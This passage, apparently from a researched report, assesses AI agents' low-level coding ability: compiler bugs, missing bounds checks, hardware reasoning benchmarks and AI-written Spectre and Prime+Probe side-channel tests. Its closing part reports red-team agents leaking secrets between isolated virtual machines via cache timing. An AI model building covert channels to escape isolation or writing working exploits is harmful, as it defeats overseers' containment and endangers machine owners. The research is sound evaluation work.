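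That figure is misleading because one query, which looked for rows whose value doesn't appear in another table, took 7,432 seconds, or about 98% of the total. The other operations together were roughly ten times slower than with GCC. The blog says the compiler keeps copying values between registers and memory, which makes each pass through a loop several times slower, and that this slowdown compounds over a billion passes. But it doesn't compound, because if each pass takes ten times as long, the whole loop also takes ten times as long. SQLite compiled with GCC ran the query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion passes, so it must have used a quicker way of looking up the rows. The other version apparently didn't, perhaps because the compiler had mistranslated part of SQLite. If so, SQLite returned the right answer to every query despite containing a serious error.

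The difference was modest on a smaller program, a simulator of a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer). Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* reports that the simulator ran 2.76 times slower when compiled with the Claude C Compiler than with GCC with optimisations, and 12% faster than with GCC without them.

The blog also reports an attempt to build Linux for x86-64. The agents' compiler accepted all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors because the compiler had generated incorrect descriptions of some of the kernel's internal tables. This seems to conflict with Carlini's report of a working kernel. One possible explanation is that his demonstration used GCC's assembler, which writes those descriptions.

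A compiler's worst fault is miscompilation, when it accepts a valid program and silently produces machine code that does something else. Regehr (2026), in *claude c compiler*, searched for such cases with two tools from his research group, Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs. An earlier report on the project's web page had found that the compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong. One of the programs that failed in Regehr's own tests contains a division that amounts to this:

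```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

The right answer is 1,119,164,001. A compiler that wrongly treats `a` as signed reads the same bits as −937,475,291 and gets −312,491,763. Most of the bugs Regehr found were similar mistakes about whether a number is signed or how many bits it has. One bug could make a signed comparison behave like an unsigned one, the same mistake as using `ja` instead of `jg`.

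Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with no other guidance. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 more tests with each tool and found no miscompilation. The miscompilation rate on such programs is therefore below about 1 in 67,000, with 95% confidence. Codex went badly wrong once, on a reduced program that broke the rules of C and so had no correct result.

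Compilers written by people have such bugs too. In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that every compiler they had tested with Csmith crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. They found more than 325 bugs in three years. But most bugs in a mature compiler like GCC are in the complicated code that optimises programs, whereas the bugs in the agents' compiler, according to Regehr, are the kind that come from not reading the C standard carefully.

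Two weeks before Regehr's test, Lattner (2026) called the compiler a competent textbook implementation in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner created LLVM, a compiler framework that many languages use. He argued that several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, so the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond them. Regehr had considered that possible, but after 11 small fixes the compiler handled hundreds of thousands of new programs. This result is evidence against the strong form of Lattner's claim, at least for the part of C that the two tools cover. However, the compiler also failed with the kernel's linker, and on some systems it couldn't find the standard files for a simple "hello world" program. These failures support a weaker form of the claim.

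Both men point out that the models had seen existing compilers in training. Cutting off the internet didn't remove that knowledge. The compiler shows that agents can write a large, exacting program that generates machine code when the design is well known and the tests are good. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle code for which no model has seen an example. *LLVM-Bench* (2026), which collects 423 real problems from LLVM's history, found that current methods have limited success at repairing a mature compiler.

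### A missing length check

The most common security weaknesses in C come from how programs handle memory. C doesn't check that a program stays inside the memory it has reserved, so the programmer has to write those checks. The function below copies a name out of a message. The first byte of the message gives the name's length, and the name follows.

```c
int copy_name(char name[32], const unsigned char *msg, size_t size) {
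    if (size == 0) return -1;
    size_t n = msg[0];
    if (n > size - 1) return -1;   // check 1: is the whole name there?
    if (n > 31) return -1;         // check 2: does it fit?
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, n);
    name[n] = '\0';
    return 0;
}
```

Without the first check, if a message gives the name's length as 20 letters but contains only five, the function also copies the next 15 bytes of memory, which may be private. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, disclosed in 2014, was a missing check of this kind. Without the second check, a long name overwrites memory beyond the 32 bytes reserved for it.

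If a model leaves out both checks, the code still compiles and correctly copies "Ann", "Bartholomew" and every other name of up to 31 letters, so a test suite of ordinary names passes. Even a test with a false length may pass, because reading a few bytes too many seldom crashes a program. Developers therefore use sanitizers, compiler options that add a check to each memory access and stop the program if an access is out of bounds. But a sanitizer detects the error only if a test includes a message that triggers it.

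### How often models leave out the checks

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents write code that both works and resists attack. They took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects in seven languages, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. For each vulnerability, the agent had to replace a function in one task, a whole file in another and a larger part of the program in a third. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

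Six frontier models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best model, Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for only 25.1%. Across the six models, the average rate of working, secure code was 30.0% for C and 19.4% for C++, although C++ accounts for only six of the 150 vulnerabilities.

The models did best on memory safety, at 34.3%. Wu and colleagues explain that checking lengths and null pointers is part of good programming in general, so a capable model often adds these checks unasked. Other weaknesses depend on rules that the code doesn't contain, such as which data a web server may reveal, and the models almost never got those right.

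The benchmark contains only places where the original developers made a mistake, and it favours complicated ones, so these percentages don't mean that two-thirds of all C code from models is unsafe. The original developers would score zero on it. The result does show that models repeat human mistakes. Security experts who examined failed attempts found that Fable 5 and Sol had often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

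Agents also copy mistakes from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. In both tasks of a pair, the agent must write the same missing code, at a place where a memory error once existed. Similar code elsewhere in the project contains the necessary check in one task but not in the other. The researchers ran each task five times with each of five models, then tested the resulting code with an input known to trigger the original error.

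GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91% of attempts when the nearby code was safe, but only 42% when it was unsafe. Across the five models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points. In one task, Sol read a similar function in a neighbouring file, then included a bounds check if that function had one and omitted it otherwise. A warning not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

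When the researchers asked the models to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the models found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. So the main problem in this test is that models don't apply their knowledge of why a length check matters when writing code to fit the surrounding code.

SecureVibeBench, another test of C and C++, gave a similar result. It uses 105 tasks based on past vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the best combination of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

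### How wrong code passes a test

Tests can miss errors in ways other than leaving out the difficult input, as happened in the name example. Sun and colleagues count code as working if the project compiles, so an empty function would pass. It would also pass the security test if it never reached the dangerous step. The compilation rule probably doesn't explain the large difference between safe and unsafe surroundings, because it applies to both, but the 91% may overstate how often Sol's code did what it was supposed to do.

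A model can sometimes pass a security test without writing secure code. Wu and colleagues took many of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection, whose tests often searched the source code for certain text, so adding the right comment was sometimes enough to pass. They had experts rewrite the tests to attack the running program. They also pasted the lines of the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that this version still failed.

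A project's own tests may not cover a new feature at all. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), a study of changes to open-source projects, found model-written changes that passed every test but lacked the intended fix or feature. This happened when the original change hadn't come with new tests.

Automatic scanners, which search source code for dangerous patterns without running it, miss many weaknesses that human readers find. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an older experiment on code from GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant. The scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while people who read the code found it in 73.84%.

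### Parallel, embedded and inline assembly code

Tests are least reliable for code that runs in parallel, like the message and marker example in the previous section, and for code that works directly with hardware.

There is less evidence on parallel code than on ordinary C. *Kaizen* (2026) examined programs that models had translated from CUDA, a system for programming graphics chips, to OpenMP, which runs code in parallel on ordinary processors. Success depended heavily on the program. For two programs, up to 94% and 100% of the translations compiled, but none gave correct results on a variety of inputs. For two others, the best results were 100% for both compiling and correctness. On TIS-100, where a model has to coordinate up to twelve processors, no model in ISA-Bench solved more than three of the seven tasks.

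The closest result for embedded code comes from programs for the controllers that run factory equipment. These controllers repeat a cycle of reading sensors, running a program and setting outputs many times a second. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) checked the outputs after each cycle for programs by five models, including GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o. Of 6,020 attempts, 76.41% passed. More attempts ran but behaved wrongly (12.39%) than failed to compile or build (8.65%).

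None of these studies measures inline assembly, which is assembly that a programmer inserts into a C function. Kernels use it for operations that C can't express. The C compiler doesn't work out what the inserted instructions do, so the programmer has to list the registers they change. If the list leaves one out, the compiler may keep a variable in that register, and the inserted code then overwrites it. The mistake can go unnoticed for years, until someone edits a nearby line and the compiler assigns registers differently. The agents' compiler had to process a lot of inline assembly to build Linux, but processing it doesn't require writing any. Later sections cover patches that agents have written for Linux and code that measures a processor's timing.

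### Whether feedback removes the errors

One view is that these failures occur mostly because models have to write code without feedback, and that they will become less common as agents compile, run and test more. The compiler is the best evidence for this. It miscompiled 5% to 14% of random programs at first, but none of about 400,000 after another agent fixed the bugs using only 11 short failing examples. The retries in ISA-Bench also support this view, even for small models. Models have improved quickly too. The Opus version that compiled Linux came only a few months after the one that couldn't compile any large project.

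The other view is that models have a lasting weakness with exact low-level rules. The evidence for it includes the end of the compiler project, when new features and fixes frequently broke existing features, and the security results. The agents in the study by Wu and colleagues could build, run and test their code for up to 500 steps, yet three-quarters of the best model's results were broken or vulnerable. More work didn't help, as Fable 5 took the fewest steps and had the most secure code, while three models that took about twice as many did worse. In one attempt, Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed, but its code still failed all four security tests after passing all 14 hidden functional tests.

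The security results fit the first view better than they seem to, because those 33 checks never included an attack. The agents could have tested for security, but nothing told them to. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, Sol's rate of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by 15.6 and 16.9 percentage points, and a fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, by only 1.1. The gains from a single sentence show that the first three models already had some of this skill, although they still failed about half of the memory-safety tasks.

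Showing an agent how an attack on its code succeeded also helps. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system that attacks each function an agent has changed and, when an attack succeeds, shows the agent what happened. With up to five rounds of feedback, security scores rose for every combination of agent and model tested, and the code mostly kept working. The tasks were in Python, so the result may not carry over fully to C, but sanitizers and fuzzers could supply similar feedback for memory errors.

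The evidence therefore suggests that feedback removes errors, provided someone supplies a test that exposes them. GCC provided such a test for the compiler, because any C program has a known correct result to compare with. Secure code has no such reference, since it has to withstand inputs that nobody has thought of. Even a good test may miss errors that depend on timing or memory order.

Writing code that works well enough is easier for an attacker than for a developer of ordinary software. Exploit code is usually short, has to work on one kind of target and doesn't need to handle every input safely. If it fails on a test machine, the attacker usually finds out at once. A model's tendency to leave out length checks is therefore weak evidence that it can't write exploits. Those omissions also increase the number of exploitable programs.

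## Reasoning about processor design and performance

Nearly all the tests so far depended only on what code computes. Some exploits, such as those that use timing side channels, also depend on how a particular chip runs the code. Most tests of what models know about this come from researchers who want to help chip designers, so the tests rarely involve attacks. They show that models are much better at explaining what hardware does than at quantifying it.

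### Textbook facts and exam problems

*QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,671 questions about computer architecture and sorts them by skill into recall, analysis, design and implementation. In branch prediction, for example, recall means knowing what the predictor's tables store, and analysis means working out which of two predictors makes a given program run faster. Design means proposing a predictor for a given pipeline, and implementation means writing one for a simulator. The table shows five of the ten models in the main comparison.

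| Model | Recall | Analysis | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 73.0% | 79.4% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.1% | 72.8% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 48.9% | 57.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.2% | 34.6% | 26.2% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.2 beat the non-reasoning GPT-5 by 24, 22 and 33 percentage points on the three harder skills, but by only 2 points on recall. Prakash and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering matters for those three. GPT-5.2 is also a newer model, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain. But the small difference in recall suggests that the gain doesn't come from knowing more about the subject.

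The recall questions are easier partly because of their format. The benchmark's 1,547 multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, while most of the harder questions come from university exams and competitions and need a written answer. But lucky guesses explain little of the gap in scores. Even if we assume that Llama 4 Maverick guessed among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 80% of the answers. The design and implementation scores are less precise because they come from only about 140 questions.

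Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the written answers. Its grades matched those of human experts on 827 of 925 sampled answers. It wrongly accepted 47 and wrongly rejected 51, so its errors almost cancel out in the average.

The experts also noticed recurring mistakes in how models tracked a system's changing state, predicted how code would use the hardware, and interpreted memory addresses. Some models treated addresses as counting words rather than bytes, which is unusual, but answered the question correctly once the prompt stated the convention. This kind of mistake can make every number in an answer wrong even when the explanation is sound.

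### One table, two loop orders

A small example shows how far apart an explanation and a number can be. A table has 256 rows and 1,024 columns of four-byte numbers, and C stores it row by row. A program can add up its 262,144 numbers in either of two orders:

```c
for (int r = 0; r < 256; r++)          // row by row
    for (int c = 0; c < 1024; c++)
        sum += table[r][c];

for (int c = 0; c < 1024; c++)         // column by column
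    for (int r = 0; r < 256; r++)
        sum += table[r][c];
```

When a number isn't in the cache, the processor fetches the whole cache line that contains it. Here a line is 64 bytes and holds 16 numbers. The cache is 32 kilobytes, so it holds 512 lines. It starts empty and loads a line only when the program accesses a number in it.

Going row by row, the program misses the cache once every 16 numbers, or 16,384 times in total. Going column by column, it finds each number in a column on a different cache line, so a column uses 256 lines. The cache has room for 512, so those lines should still be there when the program reaches the next column. By this reasoning, both orders cause the same number of misses.

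But this cache has 64 sets of eight lines each, and a line's address determines its set. Addresses 4,096 bytes apart belong to the same set, and each row of the table is 4,096 bytes long, so all 256 lines of a column must share eight places. If the cache always discards the least recently used line, each line is gone before the program returns to it, and every access misses. Adding 64 unused bytes to the end of each row fixes this by spreading the column evenly over the 64 sets.

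| Order | Length of a row | Cache misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row by row | 4,096 bytes | 16,384 |
| Column by column | 4,096 bytes | 262,144 |
| Column by column | 4,160 bytes | 16,384 |

Someone who has learned that column order is slow would explain the middle case convincingly and get the last case wrong by a factor of 16. Even the correct number of cache misses isn't enough to work out the running time, because a processor can wait for several misses at once and many chips try to fetch cache lines in advance.

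### Comparing designs and calculating their costs

In *PERFREASONING*, Zhao, Sankaralingam and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested both abilities on accelerators, chips that specialise in large matrix calculations. They used a simplified chip with a main memory, a small buffer and units that multiply and add. A *mapping* specifies how to cut the matrices into tiles, in what order to loop over the tiles and which matrices to keep in the buffer.

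One of their examples multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of inputs by an equally large matrix of weights. The first mapping handles 128 rows of inputs at a time, so it has to load all the weights 32 times. The second handles one column of weights at a time, so it has to load all the inputs 4,096 times.

| | 128 rows at a time | One column at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of the whole input matrix | 1 | 4,096 |
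| Transfers of the whole weight matrix | 32 | 2 |
| Transfers of the whole output matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers moved to or from main memory | 570,425,344 | 68,769,808,384 |
| Numbers the buffer must hold | 541,184 | 34,832 |

In one part of the benchmark, models judged which of two mappings moves less data or needs less buffer space. Each comparison came in three wordings, and a model's score is its lowest accuracy across the three, so a model can't score well by agreeing with every statement. The strongest models scored 92.6% to 95.4%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 82.4%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored only 61.7% on a similar test with more lenient scoring.

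In the other part, each model had to write a Python program that calculates both quantities for any mapping. The researchers ran each program on 216 cases. A program passed a case only if both its numbers matched those of Timeloop, an established analysis tool, to within one part in a million.

At its medium to maximum reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed 84.7% to 88.4% of cases on average. No other model averaged as much as 45% at any setting, and together the others averaged less than 15%. A model could do well on the comparisons and still write a poor program. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on the comparisons, with 95.4% at its high setting, but in one run at that setting its program passed only 3.7% of cases.

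Results varied widely between runs because one wrong rule can make a program fail most of the cases. In one set of runs, a program by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 80.1% of the cases, while one by Sol at its maximum setting passed none. Sol therefore leads only on average, and other models occasionally write a good program. Sol and GPT-5.5 both produced programs that passed exactly 88.4%. These programs may have failed the same 25 cases, perhaps because the prompt didn't make a Timeloop convention clear.

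The pass criterion is strict, since a program that is always 1% off scores zero. But many of the wrong traffic figures were off by several orders of magnitude, so they would have failed a looser criterion too.

A program can miscount transfers and still rank mappings correctly. If it left out the output matrix, it would count 33 transfers for the first mapping above and 4,098 for the other, instead of 34 and 4,099, and the first would still come out far ahead. Counting everything twice would double every total without changing any ranking. Across 31 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the programs ranked 78.5% of pairs correctly, about the same as the 78.3% when the models compared the mappings directly. A program that miscounts but ranks correctly can help choose between two designs, but it can't establish whether the data will fit in a buffer of a given size.

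Zhao and colleagues also let models revise their programs up to three times without running them or seeing their scores. The average pass rate rose only from 14.0% to 16.7%. Across 41 combinations of model and setting, the score never changed in 18, ended lower in ten and ended higher in seven. GPT-5.5 at its low setting improved from 0% to 77.3%, which accounts for 1.9 of the 2.7 percentage points gained.

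The models sometimes wrote a better version but failed to identify it as better. Picking the best version each time would have raised the average to 22.9%. At its high setting, GPT-5.5 turned a program that passed nothing into one that passed 88.4%, then revised it into another that passed nothing. Running each program on a single case with a known answer would have exposed the ones that fail everything.

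These results don't carry over directly to the processors an attacker would target. The mapping determines what an accelerator's buffer holds, while the contents of a CPU's cache depend on the hardware's replacement policy. The benchmark also leaves out pipelines and branch prediction, and Timeloop's figures are calculated rather than measured on a chip.

### Answers from recorded data

A model can avoid some of these calculations if someone has already recorded what the processor did. In *CACHEMIND*, Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues (2026) simulated three programs under four rules for deciding which cache line to discard. They recorded the accesses to the processor's last-level cache and wrote 100 questions about the results. Seventy-five have an exact answer, such as whether a given instruction's access to a given address was a hit. The other 25 mostly ask for analysis or explanation,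 such as why one rule works better than another for a given instruction.

The records take up 4.52 gigabytes, far too much for a model to read, so a retrieval system has to find the relevant part first. The researchers built two such systems. Sieve filters the records by program, rule, instruction and address, while Ranger has GPT-4o write a short program that searches the records.

| Retrieval system | 75 exact questions | 25 analysis questions |
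|---|---|---|
| Sieve | 66.67% | 84.80% |
| Ranger | 89.33% | 64.80% |

Ranger did better on the exact questions because it can handle requests that Sieve's fixed filters don't cover. Sieve's advantage on the analysis questions may come from the background it always supplies, such as statistics for the instruction and the surrounding code. In a separate check with ten questions, Ranger found the right data for nine, Sieve for six and LlamaIndex, a general-purpose retrieval tool, for one. LlamaIndex retrieves text with a similar meaning, which doesn't help when two records differ by a few digits.

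Poor data can also make a model fail at a task it can otherwise do. One question required splitting a memory address into the parts that select a cache set and a position within a cache line. Every model got it wrong when Sieve returned incomplete information about the cache, but the same models got it right when Ranger returned the correct line size and number of sets.

None of the five models correctly answered any of the five counting questions, which required counting every matching event in the data. When asked whether an access was a hit or a miss, they were right 83% to 87% of the time. However, 94.91% of accesses in one of the traces are misses, so a model that always answers "miss" could also score well if the questions have a similar mix. The models range from GPT-3.5 to o3, and newer ones would probably do better.

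Tests on graphics chips show the same dependence on data. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Parallel Code Performance?* (2025), models judged whether calculation or memory bandwidth limits a program's speed. Working from source code alone, the best model was right 64% of the time, not far above the 50% that guessing would give if both answers were equally common. When the models also received measurements from a run of the program, they classified every program correctly.

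### What is missing for real processors

In *CPU-Eval*, the test closest to real CPUs, Iwata, Masuda and Ishihara (2026) had seven models write 339 parts of six RISC-V processors, including caches and branch predictors, in hardware description languages. They put each part into its processor and ran test programs on a simulation of the whole processor. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 62.86% of first attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 47.46%. Within ten attempts, their success rates rose to 82.89% and 63.42%.

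Most of these tests check whether the processor computes the right results. A bad branch predictor slows a processor down but doesn't change its results, so Iwata and colleagues added checks for some parts, such as comparing the number of cycles a test program takes with the expected number. Even so, a high score mainly shows that a model can write working hardware. The processors' designs are also public, so models may remember some of them.

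Agents are reasonably good at improving a design's performance when they have a simulator. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 20 design problems, some about CPU cores. With a ready-made simulator and repeated feedback, all four matched or beat the reference designs overall. Without feedback, only GPT-5.5 did, and its predictions of how its designs would perform met the benchmark's standard in 15% of cases.

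Trial and error can make up for poor predictions. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, describes a branch predictor that two coding agents designed for a competition. One agent proposed changes and the other criticised them. They tested more than 2,300 versions in shortened simulations, ran 31 in full and kept six changes.

No published test seems to measure whether a general-purpose language model can predict how many cycles a short sequence of CPU instructions takes. Specialised tools for this exist, and Abel and Reineke (2021) report in *uiCA* that the tools' average errors against real hardware range from 9% to 36%. In a similar test, language models could predict how long each of the two ways of adding eight numbers from the first section takes on Arm's Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A72. There also seem to be no tests of whether models can tell which jumps a particular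 chip will mispredict, or whether they understand the timing of x86 chips better than Arm chips.

The closest evidence concerns whole programs or large parts of them. *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026) gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the running times of parallel code on one, two and four threads and had it predict the times on eight and 16. The paper concludes that such models can predict the trend but may not get the exact times.

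Some questions can't be answered by reading. Chip makers disclose little about their branch predictors, so researchers have to work out the designs from experiments. *Dissecting Conditional Branch Predictors of Apple Firestorm and Qualcomm Oryon* describes one such effort. An attacker's agent could do the same if it can run code on the target chip and time it, but it would also need to design a good measurement and interpret the result. Neither QuArch nor PerfReasoning tests those skills.

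## Writing processor side-channel tests: the uGen experiment

A side-channel test is a program that tries to make a particular processor leak a known secret, so that the machine's owner can check whether its defences work. Writing one involves both designing a measurement and interpreting the result. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, May 2026) reports how well language models write such tests for two well-known attacks. The models succeeded in most attempts, but only when given reference documents based on working attack code.

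### Why these programs are hard to get right

The corrected lookup function from the first section returns the right result for every index, but it may still leak. Whether it does depends on how far the processor runs ahead before the comparison finishes and on what the cache holds at that moment, neither of which is visible in the source code. Two versions of a test can contain the same statements in a slightly different order and compute the same values, yet only one may detect the leak.

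The details also vary from chip to chip. The three processors in the uGen study, from Intel, AMD and Arm, differ in cache layout, in how a program reads the time and in how long a cache miss takes. Vendors leave much of this undocumented and change it between generations. They also release updates that close leaks, after which even a correct test detects no leak.

A failed side-channel test is hard to diagnose because it only reports no leak, whereas a compiler error usually points to a line of code. The chip may be safe, other programs may have disturbed the measurement, the test may be calibrated for a different chip, or the code may be wrong. Even a mostly correct test may detect nothing, because one faulty element can hide the leak completely.

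### With and without reference documents

Dipta and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder, released between May 2024 and July 2025, on two attacks. The first was the original variant of Spectre, in which the processor wrongly guesses that a bounds check will pass and runs the code that follows it. The second was Prime+Probe, in which an attacker fills part of the cache with data and later uses timing to check whether another program has pushed that data out.

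The models first worked without documents. One agent wrote the program, and another ran it and reviewed the result. The researchers then compared the failed programs with working ones to find which elements each model tended to get wrong. For each element that a model couldn't restore by itself, uGen produced a short document explaining why the element matters and how to add it. The researchers accepted a document once the model could use it to repair an incomplete program in four out of five runs. Finally, the models wrote programs from scratch with the documents available.

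A Spectre program counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the secret's bytes. Random guessing would get about one byte in 256 right, so luck can't explain a success. But the task description included the secret, so matching bytes alone don't prove a leak. The reviewing agent also used the processor's performance counters. The standard for Prime+Probe was lower. The program only had to show a small timing difference when the victim ran and didn't have to recover any secret.

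The table shows the share of successful runs on an AMD processor, with ten runs for each figure.

| Model | Spectre, no documents | Spectre, with documents | Prime+Probe, no documents | Prime+Probe, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0% | 70% | 0% | 80% |

The two conditions allowed different numbers of revisions, so the documents may not account for the whole improvement. With ten runs each, GPT-4o's rise from two successes to six on Spectre could be partly luck, but the other five increases are too large for that.

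Without documents, Qwen3-Coder got each element of the Spectre program right in more than half of its runs, but never got all of them right in the same run. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on Spectre without documents and best with them. Its 90% therefore probably reflects its skill at following precise guidance more than what it knew beforehand.

The best result was on an Arm server chip, where Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded at Spectre in all ten runs. On the AMD processor, average costs ranged from $1.15 to $3.01 per program, and average times from just under four minutes to just over seven. According to the study's abstract, a working program can be produced for $1.25 in under four minutes, but no combination of model and attack in the results averaged both. Qwen3-Coder averaged $1.25 on Spectre but took almost six minutes. These figures exclude the work of preparing the documents.

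### Which parts of the system mattered

Dipta and colleagues ran four versions of uGen with Qwen3-Coder to find out what each part contributes, using Spectre on the Arm server chip. All four could compile and run code. Some also had hardware tools that provided extra information, such as the cache's layout and measured timing. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for ten runs.

| Agents | Reference documents | Hardware tools | Success | 95% interval |
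|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | no | yes | 0% | 0–28% |
| One | yes | yes | 50% | 24–76% |
| Several | yes | no | 10% | 2–40% |
| Several | yes | yes | 70% | 40–89% |

The single agent without documents left necessary elements out of its programs or put them in the wrong order. It could run the programs and measure the chip, but when a program found no leak, the agent often attributed the result to noise or the processor's defences instead of its own code, and stopped too early. An owner who relied on this agent for a security check might conclude that a vulnerable machine was safe.

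Documents helped with the missing elements, but they weren't enough without hardware tools. The reviewing agent couldn't tell a badly calibrated program from a badly written one, and the programming agent fell back on training-data assumptions that didn't suit the Arm chip.

Dipta and colleagues conclude that uGen needs documents, hardware tools, and separate agents for writing and reviewing. The evidence is fairly strong for the documents and tools but weak for the separate agents, where it rests on the difference between five successes and seven. If both versions had a 60% chance of success, a gap of at least two would still appear about half the time.

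### Understanding or good scaffolding

Much of uGen's success seems to come from its scaffolding, meaning the software, instructions and documents around the model. The documents are based on working attack code, and the researchers refined them on the same two attacks used in the final test. For Spectre, human experts also revised one of Qwen3-Coder's six documents and five of GPT-4o's eight, while Claude Sonnet 4's five needed no changes.

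Documents that GPT-4o produced worked much less well for the other two models. They seem to be partly tuned to GPT-4o's habits, since documents that only supplied missing facts should have helped any model that lacked those facts. The finished programs often resembled the reference programs, with changes to particular parts.

The models did more than copy, though. The researchers prepared the documents on the AMD processor, yet success rates on the Intel and Arm chips were similar, at 60% to 100% for Spectre and 70% to 80% for Prime+Probe. The hardware tools supplied the measurements for each chip, but the models still had to write code that used them correctly. The researchers also replaced the vulnerable function with five others, chosen because the reference program wouldn't work on them unchanged. In 25 runs per model, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 72% of the time and the other two models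 each succeeded 64% of the time.

So with good documents and measurements, these models could adapt a known attack to a new chip or a somewhat different victim, but they couldn't reliably work out the attack on their own. uGen produced no new attacks, and its programs leaked planted secrets from functions the researchers had supplied. Dipta and colleagues argue that such programs help defenders test their machines today, while attackers would need considerably more work to turn them into real exploits.

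The results provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o was already two years old when the study appeared, and no published repeat seems to use a current frontier model. The most informative test to repeat would be the one in the first row of the second table, where a single agent has hardware tools but no documents. A high score there would show that the model no longer needs documents explaining how the attack works.

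### A newer model measures a processor

The nearest thing to a repeat is *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026), which had agents investigate RISC-V processors by running experiments on them. The agents had to answer 26 questions about properties that matter for Spectre-type attacks, such as how many return addresses the processor stores for its predictions, but they didn't have to write a working attack. All the agents used GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 model below the frontier.

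The full system divides the work among five agents. One designs an experiment, a second reviews the plan, a third writes the program, a fourth diagnoses failures and a fifth interprets the measurements. Before the fifth agent sees any data, an automatic check compares the data with predictions that the first agent had to register in advance. If a measurement is missing or the data fit two different answers, the check sends the experiment back.

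The researchers had independent answers to 16 of the questions for a commercial chip, the XuanTie C910, and to 20 for a simulated processor. Each question was attempted five times.

| Set-up | Correct on the C910 | Correct on the simulated processor | Program runs per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 17.5% | 18.0% | 75 | 3.3 million |
| One agent, with the check | 22.5% | 25.0% | 48 | 2.9 million |
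| Five agents | 68.8% | 72.0% | 40 | 13.1 million |
| Five agents, with the check | 81.3% | 83.0% | 23 | 12.9 million |

The evidence for dividing the work is much stronger here than in uGen, with a gain of more than 50 percentage points on both processors. The five agents also used about four times as much text as the single agent, so part of the gain may come from more reasoning rather than separate roles. But neither setup had a token limit, and the single agent could have continued within the same limits on plans and repairs.

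One question shows how these agents, too, could misread a result. They had to find out whether the simulated processor prefetches data, meaning that it loads data into its cache before a program requests it. The first program took 6.91 cycles per cache line to read memory in order and 15.78 to read it in shuffled order. The researchers had switched prefetching off, so the gap had another cause, even though prefetching would also explain it.

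Without the check, the agents repeated the timing test three times with small changes, got the same gap and wrongly reported prefetching. Repeating the test could confirm that the gap was real but could not identify its cause. With the check, the system detected that the agents had left out a second measurement in the plan, which tested whether a cache line that the program had never touched was already in the cache. The agents added this measurement and found the line in the cache in three of 200 trials after reading in order and in two of 200 after reading in shuffled order. They correctly reported no sign of prefetching.

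Some of GLM-5.3-Flash's answers about the C910 could have come from its training data, since the C910's design is public, but it couldn't have learned the simulated processor's settings that way, because the researchers changed them and hid them from the agents. When the researchers raised the number of return addresses the simulated processor could store from 8 to 16, the agents measured 7.65 before the change and 15.75 after it, and reported the right number both times.

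The system was less dependable on speculative execution. On the C910, it failed all five attempts to measure how many instructions the processor runs ahead under various conditions. It reported findings on 23 of the 26 questions for a second commercial chip, the SiFive P550, but Lyu and colleagues didn't score those against independent answers.

The evidence on frontier models is thinner. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that in 2026 some of OpenAI's most capable models, when asked, passed secrets between isolated virtual machines through cache timing. The article also says that in most of its tests of such channels, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a method. Cooperating programs have an easier task than a program spying on another, so this doesn't show that the models could write a working Spectre attack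 unaided.

### Have models found new processor flaws?

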